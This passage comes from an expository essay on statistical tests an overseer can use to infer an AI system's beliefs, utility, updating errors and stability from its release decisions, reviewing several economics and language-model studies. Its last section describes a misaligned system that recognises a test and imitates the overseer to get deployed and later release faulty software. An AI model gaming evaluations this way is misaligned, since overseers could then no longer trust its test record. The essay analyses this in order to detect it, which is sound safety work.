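Suppose that extra money is never worth more to the system as it gets richer, and that money has the same value in both states. Buying more "safe" claims than "faulty" ones in round 1 then implies that the system thought the odds of safe to faulty were at least 9 to 1. Buying more "faulty" claims in round 2 implies odds of at most 1.5 to 1, so no prior fits both choices. In general, testing Echenique and Saito's condition means checking every set of comparisons that could produce such a contradiction, which a linear programme can do.

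Andrews measures the failure by ignoring comparisons between payoffs that are nearly equal. Here, the smaller payoff in each round is 80 per cent of the larger. The contradiction disappears if a comparison counts only when the smaller payoff is less than 80 per cent of the larger, so the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An index by Echenique and colleagues instead measures how far beliefs would have to shift between rounds, but it depends only on the order of the payoffs, so a small improvement doesn't change it.

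The assumption that money has the same value in each state matters as much here as it did for bets. Without it, the overseer could not compare what the system bought in one state with what it bought in the other, and both rounds would have an explanation. Andrews notes that Echenique and Saito have a more lenient version of their test for this case. An agent that passes it may have state-dependent utility, so its prior is again uncertain.

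Andrews presents no experiments. He writes that joint tests of this kind on language models' choices "appear not to exist", although other researchers have tested models' probabilities and budget choices separately.

### Could both agents be learning from the same evidence?

All the joint tests described so far require known inspections or known prices. *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning* (Deb and Renou, 2021) gives a test that requires neither. In its model, several agents with a shared prior see the same evidence and choose repeatedly between two actions. Their utilities can differ, and the observer sees only their actions.

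| | Software 1 | Software 2 | Software 3 | Software 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Release | Hold | Hold | Release |
| More lenient AI system | Release | Release | Hold | Release |
| Conflicting AI system | Hold | Release | Hold | Release |

If the overseer and a system have the same beliefs, each releases software whenever the probability of a fault is below their own cut-off. The overseer's choices imply that software 1 is less likely to be faulty than software 2, but the conflicting system's choices imply the opposite, so they cannot have the same beliefs about both. Deb and Renou call this pattern a *cycle* and prove that shared beliefs can explain a record exactly when it has no cycles. The more lenient system passes, and if it does share the overseer's beliefs, its choices show that its cut-off is higher.

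The choices about the first two pieces of software alone would not rule out a saboteur that shared the overseer's beliefs and released whatever it thought was faulty. The choices about software 3 and 4 do rule it out, because the AI system and the overseer both held software 3 and released software 4, and a saboteur with the overseer's beliefs would not have done that.

This doesn't give the overseer a test of shared beliefs, because it can't tell a difference in priors from a difference in cut-offs if both agents interpret the evidence in the same way. A cycle is therefore a sign of something else, such as evidence that only one of them has seen or a disagreement about what the evidence means.

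Deb and Renou use the test to look for discrimination. In their example, two employers see the same six applications. The full record has a cycle, because one employer invites a certain man and rejects a certain woman, while the other does the reverse. The choices about men alone have no cycle, and neither do the choices about women alone. The employers could therefore share beliefs but apply different standards to men and women. An overseer could split a system's record in the same way to see whether the system has one cut-off for software written by people and another for software written by AI.

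If each agent can have any private evidence, every record passes. Deb and Renou also consider a middle case in which the agents see different evidence about a fixed state, but news that is good for one is never bad for the other. This rules out only a cycle between two consecutive decisions, such as when the overseer changes from release to hold on a piece of software just as the system changes from hold to release.

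### Separating a system's preferences from its obedience

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so a record may consist of how often the model chose each option. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) models an AI that chooses for a person. With probability α, called its *compliance*, the AI chooses as the person would, and otherwise it chooses by its own utility. Both the person and the AI follow the *Luce rule*, choosing each option with a probability proportional to its utility. *Alignment* here means that the person's and the AI's utilities are proportional.

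Suppose the overseer's utilities for hold, pilot and release are 6, 3 and 1, the system's are 1, 3 and 6, and α is 0.5:

| Options available | Hold | Pilot | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Hold and pilot only | 46% | 54% | – |

The system holds more often than it runs a pilot when release is available, but less often when it isn't. Under the Luce rule, removing a third option never changes the ratio between how often the other two are chosen. A fully compliant or fully aligned system, like the overseer, would hold twice as often as it ran a pilot in both rows. Suleymanov proves that these ratios change for some options exactly when the system is misaligned and only partly compliant.

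An overseer who also has a record of their own choices can work out α from the change. They guess a value, subtract that share of their own choices from the system's, and check whether the remainder follows the Luce rule. For α = 0.5, the ratio of hold to pilot in the remainder is 1/3 in both rows. For α = 0.4, it is 0.61 in one row and 0.47 in the other, so that guess is wrong. Once the overseer knows α, they can work out the system's own utility from the remainder.

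Without the overseer's choices, the observer can usually still recover both utilities if there are at least four options, but can't tell which is the system's and which is the overseer's. Suppose a system follows its overseer's utility 70 per cent of the time and its own the other 30 per cent. If the two utilities were swapped, a system that followed its overseer 30 per cent of the time would produce the same record.

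Suleymanov's distinction matters because a compliant system and an aligned one can have identical records but carry different risks. If the system becomes less compliant, its choices stay the same if it is aligned, but the person could lose a lot if it is misaligned. But Suleymanov's model has no states or beliefs, and gives each option a single number. A system with the overseer's utility for every outcome would therefore appear misaligned if it held software back because it thought a fault was more likely than the overseer did.

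### How much does a pass rule out?

A system may pass on a short record even if it chooses at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to release after each of three results with different likelihood ratios. Four of the eight possible records fit some switching ratio, so the system passes half the time. With ten results, only 11 of the 1,024 possible records fit, so it passes about 1 per cent of the time. The test's *power* is the chance that it catches an agent that should fail, which for this system rises from 50 per cent with three results to about 99 per cent with ten.

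A test that detects random choices may still miss the systems that worry an overseer most. The overseer's two choices in the joint test show that their switching ratio is between 0.385 and 0.6. An AI system with the same utility would make the same two choices if its prior were between 0.17 and 0.24. Adding results with likelihood ratios of 0.45 and 0.55 would narrow this range to between about 0.19 and 0.22. A hundred more decisions after A's warnings would not narrow it at all. Before collecting data, the overseer can list the priors and utilities that would worry them most and calculate which ones the planned questions would detect.

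A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to spend. The model's choices scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 is perfect consistency. But each budget covered only two goods, and there were fairly few budgets, so Andrews raises the question of whether the test had enough power to detect inconsistency. He accepts that it did for the study's purpose, but expects richer problems to be more demanding. Researchers can also ask a model far more questions than they could ask a person, and he suggests having a second model search for problems that expose inconsistencies.

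Longer records cause the opposite problem, because an exact test eventually rejects almost every agent. A system that makes a random slip in 2 per cent of its choices has only a 13 per cent chance of making 100 choices without one. The overseer can allow for slips in the joint test by fixing the scale of w and finding the smallest total amount by which the inequalities must fail. If a shared w needs a much larger total than separate ones do, the agents probably differ. To judge what counts as much larger, the overseer can repeatedly split the system's own record in half at random and see how large the difference is between the halves.

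## What if the agent does not update by Bayes' rule?

The overseer can allow for random errors in a system's choices because they push the choices in no particular direction. A consistent error in updating is harder to allow for, because it pushes every choice the same way and can look like a different prior or utility.

Suppose an AI system shares the overseer's utility and prior probability of 0.2 that the software is faulty, but overreacts to evidence by squaring every likelihood ratio. The overseer shows it a pass from the weaker test suite, which 90 per cent of safe software and 60 per cent of faulty software passes. A Bayesian would put the probability of a fault at 0.14 and still hold the software back. The system squares the likelihood ratio of two-thirds to get four-ninths, puts the probability at 0.10 and releases the software, because 0.10 is just below the release threshold of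 one-ninth.

Releasing after every pass has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 8 = −0.24. Without the suite, the system would have held and got 0, so the evidence leaves it worse off. But the system calculates from its own posteriors that the suite is worth 0.084, so it would give up some utility to use it.

An overseer who assumed that the system was Bayesian would draw the wrong conclusion. A Bayesian system that released after this pass would have a switching ratio of at least two-thirds, whereas the overseer's is one-half. The overseer would infer that the system had a prior of at most 0.16 or assigned a loss of at most 6 to a faulty release, and neither is true. More results of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, because the system squares the likelihood ratio and compares it with 0.5, which is the same as comparing the original ratio with 0.71. The system therefore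 always acts like a Bayesian with the overseer's utility and a prior of 0.15.

### An error that hides a different prior

An AI system whose prior differs from the overseer's can also make the same choices as the overseer. Suppose another system has the overseer's utility but a prior of 0.5. If it were Bayesian, it would release only after a result with a likelihood ratio below 1/8. But this system cubes every likelihood ratio, and (1/2)³ = 1/8, so it releases whenever the ratio is below 1/2, just as the overseer does.

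| Result | Likelihood ratio | Overseer: probability of a fault | AI system: probability of a fault | Action of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Hold |
| "Clear" from A | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Release |
| "Clear" from C | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.18 | Hold |
| "Warning" from A | 7.3 | 0.65 | 0.997 | Hold |

The two also agree after any series of independent results, so the system passes the joint test for a shared prior and utility no matter how long the record is.

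Giving both agents software with a known fault rate of 0.2 would show a difference, but the overseer would misread it. The system's switching ratio for that software is 0.79, from which the earlier formula gives a prior of 0.28 and a loss of 5, instead of the true values of 0.5 and 8. Testing a second base rate would reveal that something is wrong, because lowering the rate from 0.2 to 0.05 multiplies the switching ratio by only 1.68 instead of 4.75. However, a system that read the evidence correctly but gave too little weight to base rates could show the same shortfall.

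The overseer can tell these two errors apart by changing the stakes. Suppose they add a later check that stops half of all faulty releases, and a stopped release has the same outcome as holding. This halves the expected loss from releasing faulty software, and the overseer doesn't need to know how large that loss is. The switching ratio should double for a Bayesian and for a system whose only fault is neglecting base rates. For the system that cubes likelihood ratios, it rises by only 26 per cent. As before, the test works only if the system believes what the overseer tells it about the check.

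### Which updating rules keep more information valuable?

Blackwell's theorem implies that no Bayesian does better with a garbling than with the original experiment. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2026) asks whether an agent that never does better with a garbling must be a Bayesian. He calls an updating rule *Blackwell monotone* if a more informative experiment never leaves the agent worse off, whatever its decision problem. The rule is *strictly* monotone if it is monotone and every improvement in information helps the agent in at least one decision problem. His main results cover rules under which the agent's posterior depends only on what the Bayesian posterior would have been. Most of the rules that economists have studied are of this kind.

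The answer depends on whose beliefs are used to judge "worse off". The agent acts on its own posterior in either case, but its action can be scored with the Bayesian posterior or with the agent's own.

Whitmeyer proves that Bayes' rule is the only strictly monotone rule of this kind when the value of information is measured using the Bayesian posterior. Overreaction can do unlimited damage, because there is no limit to the stakes of a mistaken switch. Underreaction does less harm. If an agent's posterior always lies between its prior and the Bayesian posterior, having some information is never worse for it than having none, though having more information can still be worse than having less.

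Whitmeyer's example of this carries over to the release decision. Suppose a system has the overseer's prior and utility but moves only half as far as it should from its prior. An inspection sorts 1,000 pieces of software into three grades:

| Grade | Safe | Faulty | Bayesian probability of a fault | System's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Good | 291 | 9 | 0.030 | 0.115 |
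| Fail | 209 | 191 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Excellent and good merged | 591 | 9 | 0.015 | 0.1075 |

With the full report, the system releases only the excellent software, for a total utility of 300. If the report merges the top two grades into a single "pass", the system releases all 600 pieces, for a total utility of 591 − 72 = 519. A Bayesian would get 519 with either report.

Yet the full report is better when valued by the system's own posteriors, at 0.030 per piece against 0.020 for the merged report. This is an instance of Whitmeyer's second theorem: when value is measured by the agent's own posterior, the strictly monotone rules are those that multiply the Bayesian posterior by a fixed amount and add a fixed amount (with more than two states, the multiplier is an invertible matrix). Moving halfway is such a rule, but squaring likelihood ratios is not. If an inspection certified 400 pieces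 with no faults and passed another 400 with 40 faults, the squaring system would give up as much as 0.09 per piece to have the two results merged, even though it would release after either result.

An overseer who offers ranked pairs could therefore detect the squaring system but miss the halfway one. The halfway system's other choices about this software would not reveal it either. If p is the Bayesian probability of a fault, the system values a release at 1 − 9(0.1 + 0.5p), or 0.1 − 4.5p. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.2 that gained 0.1 from a safe release and lost 4.4 from a faulty one would calculate the same value. The overseer would conclude that the system considered a faulty release 44 times as bad as a safe one was good.

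The measure that matters for the system's choices depends on how it picks inspections. A system that predicts its own future posteriors would ask for the full report. A system that has learned from thousands of past releases which reports led to good outcomes might well ask for the merged report, and it would then fail a ranked-pair test.

An exception arises when only two states are possible. An agent that updates correctly but keeps its probability between a lower and an upper limit is monotone under the Bayesian measure, though not strictly. With limits of 0.05 and 0.9, such a system would make every release decision correctly, but with a lower limit of 0.15 it would never release anything. Whitmeyer shows that this exception disappears with three or more states.

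An overseer who has only one decision problem gains little from knowing that a failure occurs in *some* problem. In an appendix, Whitmeyer fixes the decision problem and shows that more information always helps only if the agent acts as if it updated correctly but ignored some of its options. With two actions, this means the agent either acts as a Bayesian with its prior and utility would or does the same thing every time, leaving aside cases where the evidence is conclusive. For any other error, there is a pair of inspections in which the more informative one does harm, but the overseer still has to find that pair.

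Even a perfect score on ranked pairs would not quite prove that the system is Bayesian. Whitmeyer constructs a non-Bayesian rule that is strictly monotone. It limits the agent's beliefs, and the limits loosen as the experiment becomes more informative. To exclude this rule, he adds two requirements: an uninformative experiment must leave the agent's belief unchanged, and results with identical probabilities in every state must produce identical beliefs.

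### Can the overseer test the updating itself?

If the overseer can observe the system's beliefs, it can check more directly by comparing the system's average posterior with its prior. For a Bayesian the two are equal, which is called the *martingale property*. An advantage of this check is that nobody needs to know which software was faulty.

But this average is weighted by how often the agent expects each result, which may differ from how often each result occurs. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that the test is valid only if the agent's beliefs about the source of its data are correct. Suppose a system's prior of 0.2 matches the true fault rate, but it believes that inspection A clears 50 per cent of safe software and 10 per cent of faulty software, when the real figures are 90 per cent and 27 per cent. The system applies Bayes' rule correctly, and its probability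 of a fault moves to 0.048 after a clear reading and to 0.31 after a warning. It expects clear readings 42 per cent of the time, which would give an average of 0.2. But A actually clears 77.4 per cent of the software, so the average is 0.107.

An overseer who assumed that the system knew A's true reliability would conclude that it was skewing its beliefs towards "safe". A system that knew A's reliability and skewed its beliefs in this way could reach exactly the same posteriors. The overseer therefore can't tell from the beliefs alone whether the system has a wrong prior about the inspection or a wrong updating rule.

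In an example from Molavi, an agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for some state and always becomes more confident in it, moving to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to 1 otherwise. This can still be Bayesian updating if the agent gave a probability of 0.4375 to a third signal that would have ruled the state out but never comes. Molavi proves that with finitely many states, almost the only thing a Bayesian cannot do is give a positive probability to something it previously considered impossible. This holds even if the observer sees the beliefs of a very large number of identical agents, and even if the agents are right about how often each state occurs.

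The test works again in two situations. In the first, a laboratory experiment, the experimenter controls the evidence and can tell the subjects how it arises. In the second, the observer elicits the agent's beliefs about the evidence as well as about the state. The overseer could ask for the probability that the software is faulty *and* A clears it, and the probability that it is safe *and* A clears it. If the answers are 0.02 and 0.40, Bayes' rule requires the probability of a fault after a clear reading to be 0.02/0.42, or 0.048. If they are 0.054 and 0.72, it must be 0.07, and a system that then moved to 0.048 would not be updating by Bayes' rule. This check does not depend on A's true reliability. The overseer must, however, be sure that the system has seen nothing else in between, because Molavi's negative result applies again if the agent may have private evidence.

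### Martingale tests on language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The questions were forecasts of real events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. The models reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with no system prompt or with one that encouraged either critical thinking or sticking to their first view. GPT-4o then acted as a judge, reading the reasoning and rating the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The score is the slope β₁ in

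change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

The slope should be zero for a Bayesian whose beliefs about the source are correct. A positive slope means that the higher a belief is, the more it tends to rise, a pattern He and colleagues call *entrenchment*.

For step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.037, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.022 more per step than a belief of 0.2, which is small but can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. Asking for critical thinking made little difference. The average slope was 0.072 with that request and 0.075 with no system prompt. The results for debate were less consistent. On forecasts, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

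A later study points the other way. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a small batch of experiments and saw the results, taken from published data. A judge model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated how likely that model thought each ingredient or setting was to be in the best combination. These estimates agreed fairly well with the beliefs the researchers inferred from the chosen experiments (a correlation of 0.76).

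Besides the slope, Akke and colleagues used a measure called *excess movement*, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. They measure movement by the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty by one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a Bayesian, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. With the original test suite, which faulty software passes 30 per cent of the time, the overseer's beliefs move by 0.107 on average and their uncertainty falls by the same amount. The beliefs of the system that squares likelihood ratios move by 0.278 on average, while its uncertainty falls by 0.248.

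Across 1,350 searches, Akke and colleagues found positive excess movement and a negative slope in every round, whether the prompt named the chemicals, only described them or disguised the task entirely. They conclude that the models overreacted to new data. This need not conflict with He and colleagues' finding, because the models in that study mostly worked through their own arguments, while the models in Akke and colleagues' study received experimental results in every round. An AI system might become too attached to its first view of the software while reasoning about it, then revise that view too much when a test result arrives.

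Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers calculate both measures. Random errors in reading beliefs make a rational agent appear to overreact. If the judge reads a belief of 0.20 as 0.25, its next reading will probably be closer to 0.20, and the model will seem to have moved back. In a simulation with a perfect Bayesian and realistic noise, the usual slope was −0.035, similar in size to He and colleagues' average for forecasts but with the opposite sign. The correction compares each change with the belief from one round earlier, whose reading error does not affect the measured change. This brought the slope to +0.002. A similar correction reduced excess movement from 0.024 to about −0.001.

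The models still overreacted after these corrections. The flaw pushes slopes down, so it might explain some of He and colleagues' negative slopes but can't explain their positive ones. The corrections assume that the judge's errors are independent from one round to the next, which would be false if the judge misread the same model in the same way every time.

Molavi's objection applies to both studies. If a model's first beliefs are underconfident, so that events it considers 70 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time, correct updating will push its high beliefs up and its low beliefs down, giving a positive slope. If the first beliefs are overconfident, correct updating gives a negative slope. The study by He and colleagues has some evidence against correct updating from underconfident beliefs. The combinations with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts, whereas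 underconfident beliefs should have become more accurate as they became more confident. In the biochemical study, beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones, which fits either overreaction or a Bayesian correcting an overconfident prior.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoid most of this difficulty by letting the model supply its own data. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, adding each answer to the prompt before asking again. Since the answers came from the model's own probabilities, there was no outside source for it to be wrong about, and its average probabilities should not have drifted. They also read the probabilities directly from the model's output layer, so they needed no judge.

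With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. In tests of this model and OLMo-3-7B on 50 questions, drift fell when the researchers first showed the model a few answers it had given separately, and when they fine-tuned it to match its own later probabilities. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it, and it is little evidence that the probabilities are accurate. On one benchmark of common-sense questions, starting with five such answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50 to 78 per cent, the same as asking once in the ordinary way, but also raised its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.13 to 0.20. Both models are small by current standards, and the test measures how a model responds to its own answers, not to an inspection. Even so, an overseer who wants to know a system's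 prior should check whether its first and tenth answers imply the same prior.

### Wanting evidence, or avoiding it, for its own sake

An agent can update perfectly and still choose inspections oddly if it cares about its beliefs as well as about what happens. It then values an experiment at the average of V(p) + ψ(p) over the results, minus the same sum at the prior, where V is the value function and ψ is how much it likes having the belief p. As before, adding a linear function of p to this sum doesn't change the experiment's value, so a system that dislikes bad news in exact proportion to the probability of a fault makes the same choices as one without that dislike.

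A curved or broken ψ can change which inspection the system prefers. Suppose a system has the overseer's prior and utility, but training has made it averse to concluding that software is probably faulty, so that it incurs a loss of 1 whenever its probability of a fault is above one-half. A warning from inspection A has a probability of 0.226 and raises the probability of a fault to 0.65, so A's value to this system is only 0.288 − 0.226 = 0.062. A warning from the noisy copy of A raises the probability of a fault to just 0.49, so the copy keeps its full value of 0.150 and the system prefers it to A.

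This system fails a ranked-pair test even though it shares the overseer's beliefs, makes no updating errors and would release the same software given the same evidence. Its choices of inspection reveal only one function of the posterior, and the overseer cannot tell from that function alone how much of it comes from the decision, from a preference for holding certain beliefs and from faulty updating.

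To help separate these explanations, the overseer can give the system results it did not ask for and record what it does. If the system dislikes holding a belief by the same amount whichever action it then takes, that taste cannot affect the action, so an odd release decision points to its beliefs, utility or updating.

The overseer can also offer inspections after irrevocably deciding to hold the software. Holding yields 0 in both states, so no result can help even an agent that updates badly, provided it has no other use for the information, such as judging the next piece of software from the same supplier. The system above would still pay up to 0.226 to avoid seeing A's reading, and a curious system would pay to see it.

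### Several priors at once

Bayes' rule also requires the agent to have a single prior. The agent mentioned earlier, which has a range of priors and judges each option by the least favourable one, is called *ambiguity-averse*.

The basic release decision can't reveal whether a system has a range of priors and judges each plan by the worst one. Every plan for releasing the software looks worse as the probability of a fault rises, so only the highest prior in the range affects the choice. A system whose priors run from 0.05 to 0.2 would choose the same inspections and actions as the overseer. Bets would reveal the difference. Suppose the system and the overseer both value money in proportion to the amount, and value it equally whether or not the software is faulty. The system would refuse to pay 0.12 for a bet that pays 1 if the software is faulty, because the chance of a fault might be only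 0.05. It would also refuse to sell that bet at the same price, because the chance might be 0.2. The overseer would buy the bet.

With more than two states, ambiguity aversion can make information harmful. Suppose the system knows that 10 per cent of the software is faulty but doesn't know how the faults are split between the interface and the database. Without further evidence it releases the software, with an expected utility of 0.1. It then gets a scanner that flags 80 per cent of interface faults, 20 per cent of database faults and half of all safe software. The worst case is that all faults are in the interface if the scanner flags the software, and that they are all in the database if it doesn't. Either way, the worst-case probability of a fault rises to 0.15. The system therefore holds the software whatever the scanner shows, and would give up as much as 0.1 in expected utility to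 avoid using the scanner.

The harm disappears if the system can commit to a plan in advance, because it can then choose "release whatever the scanner shows" and keep its 0.1. Whitmeyer cites two results showing that Blackwell's order still holds for certain agents. Çelen proved in 2012 that it holds for agents that judge each option by its lowest expected utility, and Li and Zhou showed in 2016 that it holds for almost all ambiguity-averse agents that can commit to their actions beforehand.

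If a system refuses free information, the overseer can offer it again together with a binding plan. If the system then accepts, ambiguity aversion is a possible explanation. A system that overreacts to information and foresees its own mistakes would also welcome a binding plan, but it should not turn down both sides of the bet.

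## What if the agent's preferences change between the test and later use?

An overseer might test an AI system this month to predict what it will do next month, when the release is real. Even if the system updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, the prediction can be wrong if the system later acts on a different utility function than it did in the test.

### What stability requires

The assumption can be stated exactly by writing the system's utility as u(a, s; q, x, f, e), where a is the action, s is the state, q is the question the system faces, x is the evidence it has seen, f is the wording, and e is how likely the system thinks it is that the choice is only a test. Preferences are stable if u does not change with q, x, f or e, so that the same outcome keeps the same utility. A system with stable preferences can still respond to new stakes, because they change the outcomes. If a regulator adds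 a fine, for example, a faulty release leads to a different outcome, which may well be worse for the system.

If utility varies with the question, the overseer cannot pool the system's choices. Suppose a system with a prior of 0.2 loses 8 from a faulty release in one session and 2 in the next. In the first session, it holds after a clear reading from inspection C, which implies a switching ratio of at most 0.6. In the second, it releases with no evidence, which implies a ratio of at least 1. Each choice makes sense alone, but no single prior and utility explains both. An overseer who attributed the conflict to random errors might infer a loss that the system never had.

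If evidence changes the system's utilities, the overseer can no longer attribute a change in its action to a change in its beliefs. Suppose a system with a prior of 0.2 and a loss of 2 releases untested software. It then reads a warning that has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and describes injured users in detail. The description raises its loss to 8, so it decides not to release. The overseer would infer that the system switches at a likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.5, and therefore that its loss is between 2.7 and 4, when the loss was 2 before the warning and 8 after it. The overseer could detect the problem by giving a fresh copy of the system only the likelihood ratio, because that copy would still release the software.

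Wording matters at an earlier step, when the overseer translates a question into states, actions and payoffs. If "release the update" and "ship the patch" produce different losses, what the overseer learns using one phrase holds only for that phrase. The last step is from the test to real use. If the system's utility depends on whether it thinks the choice is real, the prediction can fail even when every earlier step succeeds. The overseer cannot detect this from a record that contains only choices the system took to be tests.

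### Do models keep to their stated principles?

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared what language models say in general with what they choose in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions on subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, each setting one principle against another, and gave the models ten paraphrases of each. They then gave the models specific scenarios, changing one detail at a time, such as a probability or the decision maker's gender. They mainly measured the difference between how often a model followed a principle in the general questions and how often it did so in the scenarios.

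The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It varied widely between questions, from a complete switch by GPT-4.1 on one about risk to no change by Gemini on one about fairness. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because, on average, it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions.

These figures overstate how unstable the models' utilities were, because many of the scenarios also changed the outcomes. GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life to save five. It would steer a car into one pedestrian to spare five, but not into two pedestrians. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the principle. But a stable utility could produce the same answers if it gave more weight to deaths the driver causes.

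Another pair of scenarios is harder to explain this way. The model chose a very attractive partner over a richer one when told that it was Peter, but chose the richer partner when told that it was Kate, with the same looks and income. Its explanation cited compatibility and did not mention gender. But a model playing Kate may be predicting what a woman called Kate would choose, in which case its answers reflect its beliefs about people rather than its own preferences.

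Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the scenarios were hypothetical, and that a model would hardly infer from them that it was really steering a car. On this view, Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of statement and observed no real choices.

### A coherent utility under one wording

The best-known evidence for stability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked about each sampled pair 20 times, ten in each order, and fitted a model in which the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

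P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are one-half, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, compared with 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

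This is good evidence that one utility can explain many questions that share a template. It is weaker evidence that the same utility holds when the wording changes, as a critic showed by rerunning the released code. The original questions asked which of two states of the world the model preferred, such as one where some number of people from one country survive a terminal illness or one where some number from another country do. The critic added what would happen to the people in the option not chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives under the original wording, but 1.7 under the new wording. For atheist and Christian lives, the ratio fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

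The critic suspected that the model had read the original question as asking which piece of news it would rather hear. News that a patient has recovered also reveals that someone was ill, and how bad that is depends on what the listener already believed. The paper's lead author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities need not match. He added that another change of wording had made little difference. He also accepted that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

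If the lead author is right about the wordings, the change in the numbers does not show that GPT-4o's utility was unstable. But the overseer could also misjudge which decision the system thinks it faces. They can reduce this risk by stating the result of each action in each state, including what happens to users if the software stays on hold. The effect of reasoning threatens stability more directly, because a utility estimated from one-letter answers may not describe the preferences of a system that deliberates for an hour before a release.

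The critic also pointed out that some models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, and that averaging over both orders makes these models look indifferent. The lead author replied that the indifference is real, because a model forced to choose between options it likes equally has to pick somehow, and the critic found this sensible. An overseer could still check by adding a small bonus to one option, as with ranked pairs. A truly indifferent model would take that option in either position, while a model with a fixed habit would keep choosing by position.

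### When the model must do what it chooses

Wang and colleagues tried to observe real choices by making 20 models from ten providers carry out the task they picked. In one of three experiments, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. In the other two experiments, the models chose which of two questions to answer or which of two professional tasks to begin.

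For the same amount of output, the models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. They also avoided questions if the person asking would not welcome an honest answer. By the study's estimates, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one at the baseline rating about one time in seven.

Preferences like these could distort a choice between inspections even if they never changed. Inspection A is worth 0.288 to the overseer and B is worth 0.16. Suppose an AI system has the overseer's prior and utility, but A means reading hundreds of pages of logs. If the tedium lowers A's value to the system by more than 0.128, the system will choose B, and the overseer will wrongly infer that the system needs stronger evidence before releasing. Giving the system a one-line result from whichever inspection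 it chooses would remove the difference in effort.

Wang and colleagues also found that cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 in the experiment on questions. Position bias explains part of this. Six of the 20 models were biased enough to pick the option in one position at least 76 per cent of the time when both options were equally attractive. Without those six, the correlation was −0.60. For the professional tasks, it was only −0.25 after a similar exclusion, too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever its cause. But the cause matters to an overseer, who can cancel a position bias by asking in both orders but cannot remove a genuine cycle that way.

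### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

The models in these experiments had no obvious reason to impress anyone. The saboteur from earlier, which gains 8 from releasing faulty software and loses 1 from releasing safe software, could have one. Suppose it recognises a test and knows that the overseer will deploy it only if it chooses as they would. No software ships during the test, so it loses nothing by imitating the overseer and gains the chance to release faulty software later. Its answers then reveal only what it knows about the overseer's utility.

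Strictly speaking, this saboteur's preferences are stable. The overseer has misdescribed the saboteur's decision, because holding the software in the test leads to deployment, which the saboteur wants. The effect on the inference is the same as if the saboteur's utility had changed. Any record of choices that the overseer's own prior and utility would produce could also come from an agent that has a different utility and wants to pass the test. Asking more questions of the same kind does not help, because both explanations predict the same answers.

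How strongly a pass indicates alignment therefore depends on how many misaligned systems would behave strategically. Suppose the overseer starts with a 10 per cent probability that the system is misaligned. Suppose also that aligned systems pass 98 per cent of the time, misaligned systems that simply follow their own utility pass 5 per cent of the time, and strategic misaligned systems always pass.

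| Share of misaligned systems that are strategic | Probability of misalignment after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 84% |
| Half | 5.6% | 73% |
| Nine in ten | 9.3% | 35% |
| All | 10.2% | 0% |

If half of misaligned systems are strategic, a pass roughly halves the odds of misalignment, while a failure multiplies them by 24. A longer test that caught every non-strategic misaligned system would lower the probability of misalignment after a pass only from 5.6 to 5.4 per cent. In the last row, where every misaligned system can pass at will, only aligned systems that made mistakes would fail, so a failure would not indicate misalignment. In practice, a failure could also come from a different prior, an updating error, or a system that wanted to avoid deployment.

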